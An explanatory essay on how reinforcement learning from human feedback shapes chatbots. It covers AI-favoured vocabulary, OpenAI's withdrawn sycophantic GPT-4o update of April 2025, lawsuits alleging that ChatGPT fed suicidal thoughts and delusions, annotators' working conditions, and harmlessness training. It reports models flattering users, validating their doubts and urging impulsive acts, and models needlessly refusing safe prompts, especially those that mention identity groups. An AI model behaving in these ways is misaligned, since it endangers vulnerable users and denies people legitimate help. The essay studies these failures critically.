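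The two companies' figures are not comparable either. Sharma and colleagues found severe vulnerability in about 1 in 300 Claude conversations, but they counted conversations instead of people and included problems such as complete social isolation and active eating disorders. The figures therefore don't show that Claude's users are worse off than ChatGPT's.

### From annotators' ratings to public language

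Human feedback may also affect people who never use a chatbot, by changing the language around them. Chatbots overuse certain words, most famously "delve", and some of these words have become more common in scientific papers and in speech. Annotators could be the source of this change if they favour these words, training on their ratings makes models use them more, and people copy the models.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, first tested the effect of training. They took 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were in wide use, and gave the first half of each to two versions of a small Llama model. One version had only pretraining, while the other also had DPO on human preferences and other training. The second version used "underscore" as a verb 125 times per million words, compared with 4 times for the first. "Nuanced" rose from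 0.6 to 51 times per million. The size of that increase is imprecise because the pretrained model used "nuanced" only about once in 2.3 million words, but the word clearly became more common. Of the 814 words that the second version used significantly more often than the first, 813 were also more common in its output than in the real second halves of the abstracts.

This is good evidence that the overuse arises after pretraining. It does not show that human feedback is the cause, because the second version had also learned from written examples how to follow instructions. Juzek and Ward argue that no other part of the training is known to cause overuse, but nobody seems to have ruled the other parts out.

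They next tested whether annotators like these words. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because technology companies often hire annotators in poorer countries. Each person compared pairs of abstracts of similar length and content, one of which contained more of the words that the trained Llama model favoured. The researchers excluded nearly half of the participants for careless answers. The rest chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4 percent of the time. This preference is small but, with 4,039 choices, unlikely to be due to chance.

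Juzek and Ward left the 21 most notorious words, including "delve", out of the experiment because readers had begun to associate them with AI. When a pair included "nuanced", participants chose the abstract with more of the favoured words only 46.6 percent of the time, possibly because that word had also started to stand out.

The exact solution for RLHF gives a rough idea of how much such a preference could matter. A preference of 52.4 percent is a gap in reward of about 0.096. Training multiplies the odds by e^(β × gap), where a larger β means harder optimisation. With β at 10, the preferred abstract would become e^0.96, or about 2.6, times as likely relative to the other. That is much smaller than the 29-fold increase in "underscore". The abstracts in the experiment also differed by several words, so the preference for any single word was probably weaker. Real annotators may have stronger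 preferences than these participants, or another part of training may contribute. The experiment supports the idea that ratings encourage the overuse, but not that they explain most of it.

It is also unclear why annotators would prefer such words. They may treat them as a sign of quality when skimming unfamiliar text. Some commentators have suggested that the words are more common in African varieties of English, but follow-up research has not confirmed this.

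The evidence that the words have spread is stronger, at least in writing. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 30,000 papers and 1,000 talks from machine learning conferences and found that words typical of language models, such as "significant", had become more frequent in both. The simplest explanation for the papers is that researchers use chatbots to write or edit them, which can spread the words without changing how the researchers themselves would write. The talks could be better evidence of a change in people's own language, but a speaker may be reading from a script that a chatbot helped to prepare.

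*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) analysed over a million hours of speech. It treated the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a natural experiment, comparing speech from before and after. It found a measurable shift in spontaneous speech towards words that ChatGPT favours, and concluded that people had absorbed the chatbot's vocabulary.

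ChatGPT became available to most of the world at once, so researchers have no similar population without it to use for comparison. Juzek and Ward also note that nearly all of the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots arrived. A convincing result therefore has to show a break from the earlier trend as well as an increase. Even a clear break after November 2022 would be an effect of ChatGPT as a whole. Only the weaker evidence about ratings and training connects that effect to human feedback.

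Using "delve" slightly more often does little harm, but Yakura and colleagues study vocabulary because it may be an early sign of wider cultural influence, which is harder to measure. Opinions may spread less easily than words, since people can pick up a word without noticing but often have reasons to resist a view they disagree with.

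## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 and the court cases

In the spring of 2025, an update made ChatGPT so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI then explained publicly which part of the training had changed the model's behaviour, which companies rarely do. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

### Five days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored early use over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. OpenAI later said that the model not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation, to limit the damage without retraining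 the model. On Monday 28 April it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out on 29 April. It blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A more specific explanation followed on 2 May. The update had combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory of past conversations and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that users' ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because they can favour agreeable answers.

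OpenAI's two posts differ on how new its use of thumbs ratings was. The company first described the ratings as an established part of how it shaped its models, but in the second post it said the update had introduced an additional signal based on them. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, wrote about the second post on his blog and was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the ratings this way for the first time, since it had collected them for a couple of years. OpenAI may have used them differently before. If it had trained on them for years without trouble, the fault would lie more in the weight they received than in the ratings themselves.

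### How small changes can add up

OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The exact solution for RLHF shows how such changes could still cause trouble together. Suppose a starting model gives a flattering reply and a candid reply equally often, and the reward for the flattering one is 0.2 points lower. With an optimisation strength β of 10, training multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(10 × (flattering reward − candid reward)). Suppose also that three changes each raise the flattering reply's reward by 0.08 points relative to the candid one's.

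| Changes included | Reward gap (flattering minus candid) | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.20 | 12% |
| Any one | −0.12 | 23% |
| Any two | −0.04 | 40% |
| All three | +0.04 | 60% |

A team that tested one change at a time would see a moderate rise in flattery, and might accept it if the change also improved something else. Most of the increase comes before the reward starts to favour flattery, which fits OpenAI's description of a weakened restraint.

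The numbers in the table are invented, and OpenAI has not published real ones. OpenAI's tests before launch did not measure sycophancy, so it could not say how far sycophancy had risen. The rollback removed all the changes at once, so the recovery does not show which of them caused the sycophancy. To isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, OpenAI would have to train the same model again without it and compare the two.

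OpenAI's explanation is still worth taking seriously, because the company admitted an embarrassing mistake and because training on simulated users' ratings produced similar behaviour in experiments by Williams and colleagues. But a company has some interest in describing such an episode as a technical accident. The episode is the clearest public case of a feedback signal changing a chatbot's behaviour for hundreds of millions of people, but the evidence for that cause is OpenAI's own diagnosis, which nobody outside the company has been able to check against the training records.

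### Why the tests missed it

Before a launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills and behaviour, safety tests, trials by expert staff, and A/B tests, in which a small share of users tried the new model. The automated tests looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, but the problem here was the model's behaviour towards ordinary users.

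OpenAI's Model Spec included a rule against sycophancy, but none of the company's pre-launch tests checked whether the model followed it. The company had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the launch process. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well. Willison considered this the biggest mistake because the company had given numbers more weight than the judgment of the people who noticed the problem.

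The A/B test was also a poor check on this change because one of its measures was users' thumbs ratings. A model trained to earn better ratings should do well in a test that counts them, whether or not it has become more useful. Adding more users would have made the result more precise without correcting this bias.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI made its most important promise in the second post. It would treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as its personality or its reliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to:

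- add sycophancy tests to the launch process
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- let some users try updates early and comment on them
- announce small updates as well as large ones, with their known limitations.

In its first post, OpenAI had also offered users a choice of personalities and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction when collecting feedback.

OpenAI added preset personalities to ChatGPT in August 2025 and has since published results from tests of how its models handle mental health conversations. It made other changes under pressure from a lawsuit. On the day Adam Raine's parents sued, the company described safeguards it hoped to improve, including easier access to emergency services. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the company later stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18. A month after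 that, OpenAI relaxed some restrictions on conversations about mental health.

The promise to block launches is harder to verify, because outsiders see the updates a company releases but seldom hear about a personality it tested and rejected.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some described the loss as like losing a friend. Within days, the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, again despite objections.

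The protesters missed the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had restored after withdrawing the April update, which the company considered more balanced than the update. Their attachment is some evidence that the model did them good. Annotators usually judge a reply within minutes, but these people had used GPT-4o for months and could compare it with its replacement. Some of them may have been lonely or ill and found real comfort in it. It would be condescending to assume that they were all mistaken about their own lives.

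But people can also miss something that was bad for them, just as Claude's users more often gave a thumbs-up to conversations where they had apparently adopted a false belief. Attachment also makes a flaw harder to correct, because withdrawing the model hurts the people who depend on it most. It also complicates OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A user who has come to rely on a chatbot every evening may be very satisfied in the long term, so rewarding that satisfaction could encourage dependence.

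The retirement of GPT-4o might have helped researchers distinguish comfort from dependence. If OpenAI had withdrawn the model from a random half of its remaining users a few months before the rest, researchers could have compared how lonely the two groups became and whether they spent more time with other people. Such a trial would need the users' consent and support for those in distress.

### Raine v. OpenAI

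Adam Raine was a 16-year-old high school student in California who started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later told it about suicidal thoughts. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they brought claims for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. Under strict liability, a company can be responsible for a defective product even if it was not careless.

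The parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son and helped him plan his death. They say OpenAI put profit ahead of children's safety and failed to warn parents of dangers it knew about. They also allege that OpenAI could have cut off conversations about self-harm with the technology it already used to block requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI, in its November 2025 answer, called the death a tragedy but denied causing it. The company said ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts years before he first used it. It also argued that he had misused the service, since its terms forbid asking for advice about suicide. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming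 the boy for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

No court has decided between these accounts, and the full chat logs that OpenAI submitted are under seal. Some claims from both accounts could be true, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still, in other messages, encourage the thoughts the user needs help with.

The two sides also compare ChatGPT with different alternatives. OpenAI's point about Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts suggests a comparison with what might have happened to him without any chatbot. His parents compare ChatGPT with a safer chatbot that would have ended the conversation or involved an adult. Richens and colleagues' definition of harm requires choosing such an alternative, which they call the default action, and a jury would in effect have to make that choice.

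The April update played no part in his death, because OpenAI released it 13 days later.

### Delusions, and people outside the conversation

On 6 November 2025 lawyers filed seven more suits in California on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The central allegation is that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's second post supports a small part of this allegation by acknowledging that the company had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The post does not say that anyone had called the model dangerous or advised against the original release.

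In other cases, relatives and former partners claim that ChatGPT fed a user's delusions. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in August 2025 at their home in Connecticut. Fortune reports that Adams's estate is suing OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that the chatbot intensified his paranoia and helped direct it at her. Soelberg's estate filed a separate suit in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT told him that he was not crazy and that people he knew were trying to kill him.

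A woman who sued OpenAI as Jane Doe in April 2026 also alleges harm from someone else's conversations with ChatGPT. Her complaint, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) reproduces in part, claims that OpenAI designed GPT-4o "to never say no". She alleges that it convinced her former boyfriend that he had discovered a cure for sleep apnoea and that powerful people were pursuing him, and that it rated him "level 10 in sanity" when he asked whether he needed help. She says he then used it to write clinical-looking reports that humiliated her. She also says that OpenAI's safety system shut down his account, that an employee restored it the next day, and that the company did nothing after she reported him. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a judge ordered OpenAI to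 keep the account suspended for about three weeks, until a further hearing. The emergency order did not decide whether her allegations were true.

Adams and Doe had not agreed to any terms of use. If the allegations are true, their cases involve harm that user ratings would not record, because only the person in the conversation can rate the responses.

Some suits concern later models or other companies. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, say that from January 2026 ChatGPT drew him from questions about Stoic philosophy towards nihilism and failed to alert anyone when he asked about ending his life. He died in April 2026, after OpenAI had retired GPT-4o. Another family alleges that Google's Gemini helped their 13-year-old daughter plan a suicide that she did not attempt. According to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'*, Google replied that it shows people in crisis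 how to reach a helpline.

### The state of the litigation in December 2026

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 of the suits against OpenAI so that one court could deal with the questions they share (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). There were about two dozen by July. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that the families' lawyers expected at least 50 and that the litigation could last for years. By 1 December the number had reached 33 (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

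The federal case over Soelberg's death is going ahead separately from the suit over his mother's. OpenAI had argued that the federal case was a duplicate, but Judge Richard Seeborg disagreed in April 2026. He did not rule on whether the model contributed to either death, but reasoned that the two questions are not necessarily the same, as quoted in Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026).

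On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, write that the suits accuse OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at serious risk.

A further 41 suits concern a gunman who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. The plaintiffs mainly argue that OpenAI should have warned the police after its safety system flagged his account, so these cases have less to do with how the model was trained. But OpenAI's defence could affect the other cases. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports OpenAI's arguments that the US Constitution protects chatbot conversations as speech and that ChatGPT is an online service,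 not a product. If the courts accept the second argument, the families in San Francisco would lose their claims of strict product liability but could still try to prove negligence.

An earlier case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, gives limited guidance. A mother sued the maker of a role-playing chatbot after her 14-year-old son's suicide, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her main claims proceed. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says the ruling treated the chatbot as a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the judge left that question open. The parties settled before the court reached the merits.

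### What a trial could establish

A trial can bring out details that large studies miss. Chat logs show what a person wrote and how the chatbot answered over months, and relatives can describe how the person changed. With that evidence, a jury might reasonably conclude that a chatbot contributed to a particular death. But OpenAI estimates that more than a million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning, and some of them would die whatever the chatbot wrote. The number of lawsuits therefore cannot show how often chatbots cause deaths.

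Showing that feedback training was responsible would require different evidence. The plaintiffs describe GPT-4o as sycophantic by design, and research on human ratings makes it plausible that such ratings contributed. The plaintiffs also have a legal reason to blame the design. Section 230, a federal law, shields online services from liability for what other people post, but Mondaq explains that courts have been more willing to hear claims about a company's own design choices. A jury could find that ChatGPT was defective because it failed to end a dangerous conversation, without deciding whether the fault came from pretraining, human ratings, written examples, the system prompt or a missing safety filter.

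The lawsuits could still help researchers if they make OpenAI's records public. With the parties' permission, experts could repeatedly send the messages from a disputed conversation to versions of GPT-4o saved before and after each stage of training, and count how often each version encouraged the user. A settlement like the one in *Garcia* would probably end the case before anyone ran this test.

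## The people who supply the ratings

RLHF affects annotators as well as users. Rating a chatbot's responses can be interesting, well-paid work, but it can also mean reading abusive text for low pay under a contract that may end without notice. Researchers can't learn about these working conditions from surveys of users or records of their conversations.

### Who the early annotators were

Developers trained the first RLHF chatbots with the help of small groups of mostly well-educated people.

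| | InstructGPT | Sparrow | Anthropic's first assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of workers | Upwork and Scale AI | An online crowdsourcing platform | Upwork and Mechanical Turk |
| Main countries | Philippines, Bangladesh, US | UK | US |
| University degree | 89% | 100% | Over 70% |
| White | 32% | 81% | 68% |

Upwork is a marketplace for freelancers, Mechanical Turk is Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and Scale AI supplies human-labelled data to AI companies. Ouyang and colleagues based the InstructGPT figures on an anonymous survey that only 19 of their roughly 40 contractors answered. The breakdown for Anthropic comes from *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a review of how developers choose values and collect data.

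These annotators seem to have had decent conditions. Of the 19 who answered OpenAI's survey, 17 thought their pay was fair, nobody disagreed, and all 19 were glad they had done the work, though people who disliked it may have quit or ignored the survey. Bai and colleagues tried to pay every worker well above California's minimum wage, but they paid Mechanical Turk workers by the task, which encouraged quick conversations. Anthropic had about 30 regular annotators, and the Mechanical Turk workers among them made 80 to 85 percent of the group's comparisons each week.

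DeepMind took the most care to check whether the work upset people. It limited how much harmful text Sparrow's annotators saw, let them skip subjects, and asked how each task had affected them. Glaese and colleagues report that people who tried to provoke Sparrow said in 12 of 533 surveys (2.3 percent) that the task had harmed their wellbeing more than similar work without harmful language. Among those who rated finished conversations, the figure was 13 of 209 (6.2 percent). In an earlier study of toxic text that they cite, it was 62.3 percent. Glaese and colleagues suspected that letting annotators skip tasks had helped, but they did not test this. One annotator pointed out that just being asked to consider a subject could be upsetting.

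Developers now publish much less about who supplies their ratings than they did in 2022, though they still describe what these people do. *Decoding Alignment* quotes Anthropic's statement for Claude 3 that several outside platforms engage and manage its data workers, who choose between outputs, evaluate them and look for safety problems. Anthropic made a similar statement for Claude 4.

### What happened in Kenya

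The best-known investigation of data work for ChatGPT concerns a safety filter, not the ranking of chatbot answers. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) reported for Time magazine that about three dozen people in Kenya had labelled text for OpenAI from November 2021, working for Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company. They labelled passages describing sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, and OpenAI used the labels to train a detector for such text. OpenAI later built the detector into ChatGPT, and confirmed that the work had also helped to remove toxic text from training data. A developer might want such a filter whether or not it used RLHF.

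Sama disputed several of the workers' claims:

| | Workers' accounts and internal documents | Sama's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful, and for some only in groups | Individual and group sessions, with therapists available at any time |

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors. OpenAI said Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit material.

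The evidence on pay is strong because Perrigo saw payslips and hundreds of pages of internal documents. The evidence on health comes from interviews with four workers, all of whom said the work had scarred them mentally. One described recurring visions of a scene of sexual abuse he had read about. Four interviews can show that the work seriously distressed some people, but not what share of the team it affected. Those who suffered most may have been more willing to talk to a journalist, or less able to.

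Sama ended the work early, in February 2022, after OpenAI also asked it to collect violent and sexual images, some of them illegal. Most of the workers moved to projects without the monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit content, and others lost their jobs. The bonus had made up 29 percent of a junior worker's combined basic pay and bonus. One worker recalled that when managers said they wanted to protect staff from such material, the staff replied that "it was a way to provide for our families".

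### What surveys of data workers can show

Later surveys reached more people. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 134 data workers in Kenya, who answered ten questions in December 2025. The researchers recruited them through a local workers' collective's messaging channel and did not pay them for taking part.

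The most common monthly salary was $200 to $300, compared with a national average of $540. About half of the respondents worked 40 to 60 hours a week. Two thirds saw graphic content at work, and 60 of the 134 saw it every day. Those who saw more of it did not consistently earn more, which suggests that a bonus like Sama's is not standard practice.

Of the 134 respondents, 120 labelled data and 67 moderated content, but only 33 verified user preferences, the task that sounds most like RLHF. The headline figures combine all of these tasks. Fifty-one people said they had worked directly for OpenAI, although some may have counted work for an outsourcing company as direct. People who join a workers' collective may have more complaints than other workers, or more time to answer surveys.

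Data workers in the United States report problems too. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025), working with the campaign group TechEquity, surveyed 160 people and conducted 15 interviews. It concluded that the poor conditions found in poorer countries were also widespread in American data work. The two groups told participants in their *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* that taking part was voluntary and that the results would support efforts "to build worker power". An open invitation with that purpose probably attracts dissatisfied workers. OpenAI's survey of its own contractors may have had the opposite bias, so neither survey gives a reliable estimate for annotators in general.

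A representative sample would be hard to draw because nobody has a complete list of the workers. Arends (2026), in *How AI’s Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, cites a count by SOMO, a Dutch research centre, of almost 500 companies that collect or label data for AI. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 of them. Confidentiality agreements also discourage workers from naming their clients. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which proposes checking whether stress changes annotators' choices, says direct evidence about people who rank responses "remains limited".

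### Experts as annotators

Chatbots now answer questions that most annotators cannot judge, so data companies have begun to recruit doctors, lawyers and people with doctorates. A cardiologist might invent a difficult case, check a chatbot's report on it and rank several responses. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) summarises an essay by Julián Posada of Yale University. Posada found the following maximum pay rates in advertisements for Outlier, Scale AI's platform for freelancers.

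| Work | Highest advertised hourly rate |
|---|---|
| Doctors in the US | $180 |
| Swahili speakers in Tanzania | $12.50 |
| Tagalog speakers in the Philippines | $7.50 |

Posada argues that better qualifications raise the advertised pay but leave the platform in control. Outlier's terms let the platform suspend payments during an investigation and close an account immediately, without notice, for any reason. He found the same wording in the 2021 terms of Remotasks, an earlier platform that recruited many workers in poorer countries.

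Specialists describe similar insecurity in interviews. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* tells the story of Victoria, a communications expert whose confidentiality agreement kept her from using her real name. At first she enjoyed watching her earnings rise. Then the client drastically cut the time allowed for each task, the platform withheld pay for work that ran over, and the number of people on the project tripled. The journalist Josh Dzieza, whom Posada cites, interviewed more than 30 platform workers, and nearly all described growing demands, shorter deadlines and falling pay. One designer earned $21 an hour until her project ended, then saw the same work reappear days later under another name at $16.

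Specialists can usually return to another profession, which protects them more than their contracts do. A Tagalog speaker with few other job offers has less power to refuse a pay cut.

### When a model does the rating

AI feedback can spare people from reading harmful text, but it also removes paid work. Anthropic's Constitutional AI project used 182,831 comparisons made by AI. If people had made them at two minutes each, they would have needed about 6,100 hours, or a year of full-time work for three people. The loss of work from one project is small, but the total could be large across an industry that trains many models.

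Annotators who would have found the material traumatic benefit from never seeing it, but others who could have tolerated it may lose an income. Developers save money in either case. The Kenyan workers' reaction to losing their contract suggests that removing a harmful job without offering another can also hurt people. Developers could reduce this loss by moving annotators to less distressing tasks at the same pay.

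Replacing annotators also reduces their influence over what models learn, which was already limited by instructions and unevenly shared. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. For *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project on a model that searched the web before answering, five of the 56 contractors provided about half of the data. AI feedback shifts more of the annotators' remaining influence to whoever writes the principles. The annotators never represented the public, so replacing them is not the loss of a democratic process, but it does remove people who might notice that an instruction makes little sense.

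### Lawsuits, unions and standards

Many of the American lawsuits concern whether annotators are employees, who are entitled to the minimum wage and overtime, or independent contractors, who mostly are not. Steve McKinney sued Scale AI in December 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Surge AI is latest San Francisco startup accused of misclassifying its workers* (2025), he alleged that Outlier had promised him $25 an hour and paid only a fraction of it. In January 2025 other contractors alleged that Scale AI had made them review disturbing images and text, which left them with post-traumatic stress and other psychological problems. A suit filed in May 2025 accused Surge AI, another data company, of requiring unpaid training and setting nearly impossible time limits.

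Infobae reports that Scale AI and other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle McKinney's case, but denied breaking the law. Up to about $4.2 million of this would go to the lawyers. By 17 November 2026, a judge had given the settlement provisional but not final approval. Another suit, in Texas, accuses the data company Mercor of wrongly treating doctors, lawyers and engineers as contractors. *AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says* (Morse, 2026) reports a similar claim on behalf of thousands of college students and others.

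American regulators have done less. Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit* reports that the Department of Labor dropped its investigation of Scale AI in May 2025. Scale AI said the feedback it received from contributors was "overwhelmingly positive".

In Europe, the campaign group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under data protection law on 27 October 2026. The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* reports noyb's claim that up to 19 trackers follow Outlier's workers and record their keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Noyb says that more than 900,000 freelancers use the platform, although not all of them rate chatbots. A researcher who studied Outlier for two years said that it had offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Even someone who worked all 24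 hours would have only about seven minutes for each task. Annotators on the WebGPT project spent about ten minutes on each comparison, so such a bonus could encourage careless ratings.

Workers have also begun to organise. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, content moderators in Kenya voted to form a union after Perrigo's earlier reporting on their work for Facebook. The country has a Data Labelers' Association too. But organising cannot stop a client from leaving. Arends reports that in April 2026 Sama announced more than 1,000 redundancies in Nairobi after Meta ended a contract there.

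Some companies have adopted voluntary standards. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews research on industry teams that tried new pay structures, mental health support and better communication with annotators. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes a public collection of human comparisons, says that Scale AI considers local living costs when setting pay. It adds that Translated, another supplier, limits sign-ups so that workers spend less unpaid time looking for tasks. The lawsuits against Scale AI are a reason to check these stated policies against workers' own accounts.

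### The method or the terms of employment

RLHF does not require low pay for raters. Senator Wyden's office cites an estimate in *Wyden, Colleagues Demand Answers from AI Companies* that the median worker on Mechanical Turk earned $1.77 an hour. Anthropic recruited on the same platform but aimed to pay far more.

Paying workers in Kenya more would also have cost OpenAI little. The contracts with Sama were worth about $200,000, enough for 16,000 hours of work at $12.50 an hour. Workers took home $1.32 to $2 an hour, so doubling their pay would have added between $21,000 and $32,000, before tax. Employers also choose whether to use surveillance, require secrecy and keep the power to withhold pay.

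Unstable work has more to do with the method, because a developer may need thousands of ratings one month and very few the next. The developer could still give annotators longer contracts or pay them between projects, but it would then bear a cost that currently falls on the annotators.

Exposure to disturbing material is the hardest harm to avoid. If developers use human ratings to teach a chatbot how to respond to threats or descriptions of abuse, somebody has to read some of that material. DeepMind's results suggest that limits and the freedom to refuse can keep the reported harm low, at least for British graduates doing occasional tasks. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same safeguards would protect people who do this work full time and cannot afford to turn it down.

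Whether a job harmed someone also depends on the alternative. Wilson and colleagues cite an unemployment rate of 67 percent among young Kenyans, so a badly paid labelling job may leave a worker better off than no job, but worse off than the same job with higher pay and less exposure. The second comparison is the fairer test of a developer, because a developer can change the terms of the work much more easily than it can change the Kenyan labour market.

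## Changes to training meant to prevent harm

If a chatbot's bad behavior comes from its reward, the obvious remedy is to improve the reward. Developers have added ratings for harmlessness, replaced some human ratings with written principles, asked members of the public to supply the principles, and tried to train sycophancy out of their models. These changes have had some success in tests but also side effects.

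### Rewarding harmlessness

For Anthropic's first RLHF assistant, Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness so they could measure how far the two aims conflict. A reward model trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. This makes sense because, when a user asks for help planning a bank robbery, a reward model trained only on helpfulness will score the more detailed plan higher, which is the wrong choice for harmlessness.

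Training on both kinds of comparison largely solved this problem, especially in large models. When the researchers raised the weight on the harmlessness data tenfold, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 percent in their smallest reward model but only 1.5 percent in their largest. They suggest that larger models are better at telling harmful requests from reasonable ones.

The chatbot itself was harder to balance. Early versions gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to how they had collected the data. Crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two replies, so the data did not show what a thoughtful reply to a harmful request looks like. A flat refusal was easy to learn and scored well. The researchers reduced the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in training. They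 hoped that later models would explain their objections to a harmful request and try to talk the user out of it, a skill they called "hostage negotiation".

An outside audit later found few good examples in the data. For *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 of the replies marked in the dataset as the harmless choice. Only 11.8 percent refused for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5 percent were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or printing a string of symbols. The remaining 43.7 percent were harmful, but less harmful than the alternative reply.

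These figures are less damning than they look. RLHF trains a model on the difference between two replies, so a choice between two harmful ones can still teach it to prefer the milder. But if broken replies often win, the model may learn to give them. The auditors tested this by training three small models on the data with DPO. They chose older models that had no extensive safety training, so that any refusals would come from this dataset. They then ran the models on XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that only sound dangerous.

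| Model | Training data | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | All comparisons | 34% | 61% |
| GPT-2 Large | Without identity terms | 23% | 49% |
| Pythia 2.8B | All comparisons | 16% | 44% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Without identity terms | 17% | 39% |
| OPT 2.7B | All comparisons | 26% | 63% |
| OPT 2.7B | Without identity terms | 21% | 59% |

Versions trained only on the helpfulness comparisons refused less than 2 percent of either kind of prompt. Training on the harmlessness data therefore made the models refuse more, but didn't teach them to distinguish well between safe and unsafe requests. The test counted any reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, so some of the refusals were actually confused replies.

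The needless refusals affected some groups more than others. Chehbouni and colleagues took prompts about discrimination and swapped in 50 identity terms. GPT-2 trained on all the comparisons refused 92 percent of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans, but only 20 percent of those that mentioned older people. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness data, where crowdworkers were trying to provoke a model, and GPT-2 seems to have learned to treat mentions of some groups as a sign of harm. Training meant to protect minorities can therefore make a chatbot less useful to them.

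The auditors also removed every comparison whose prompt contained an identity term. Two of the three models then refused fewer safe prompts, but all three also refused fewer unsafe ones. Part of the improvement may simply come from training on less harmlessness data.

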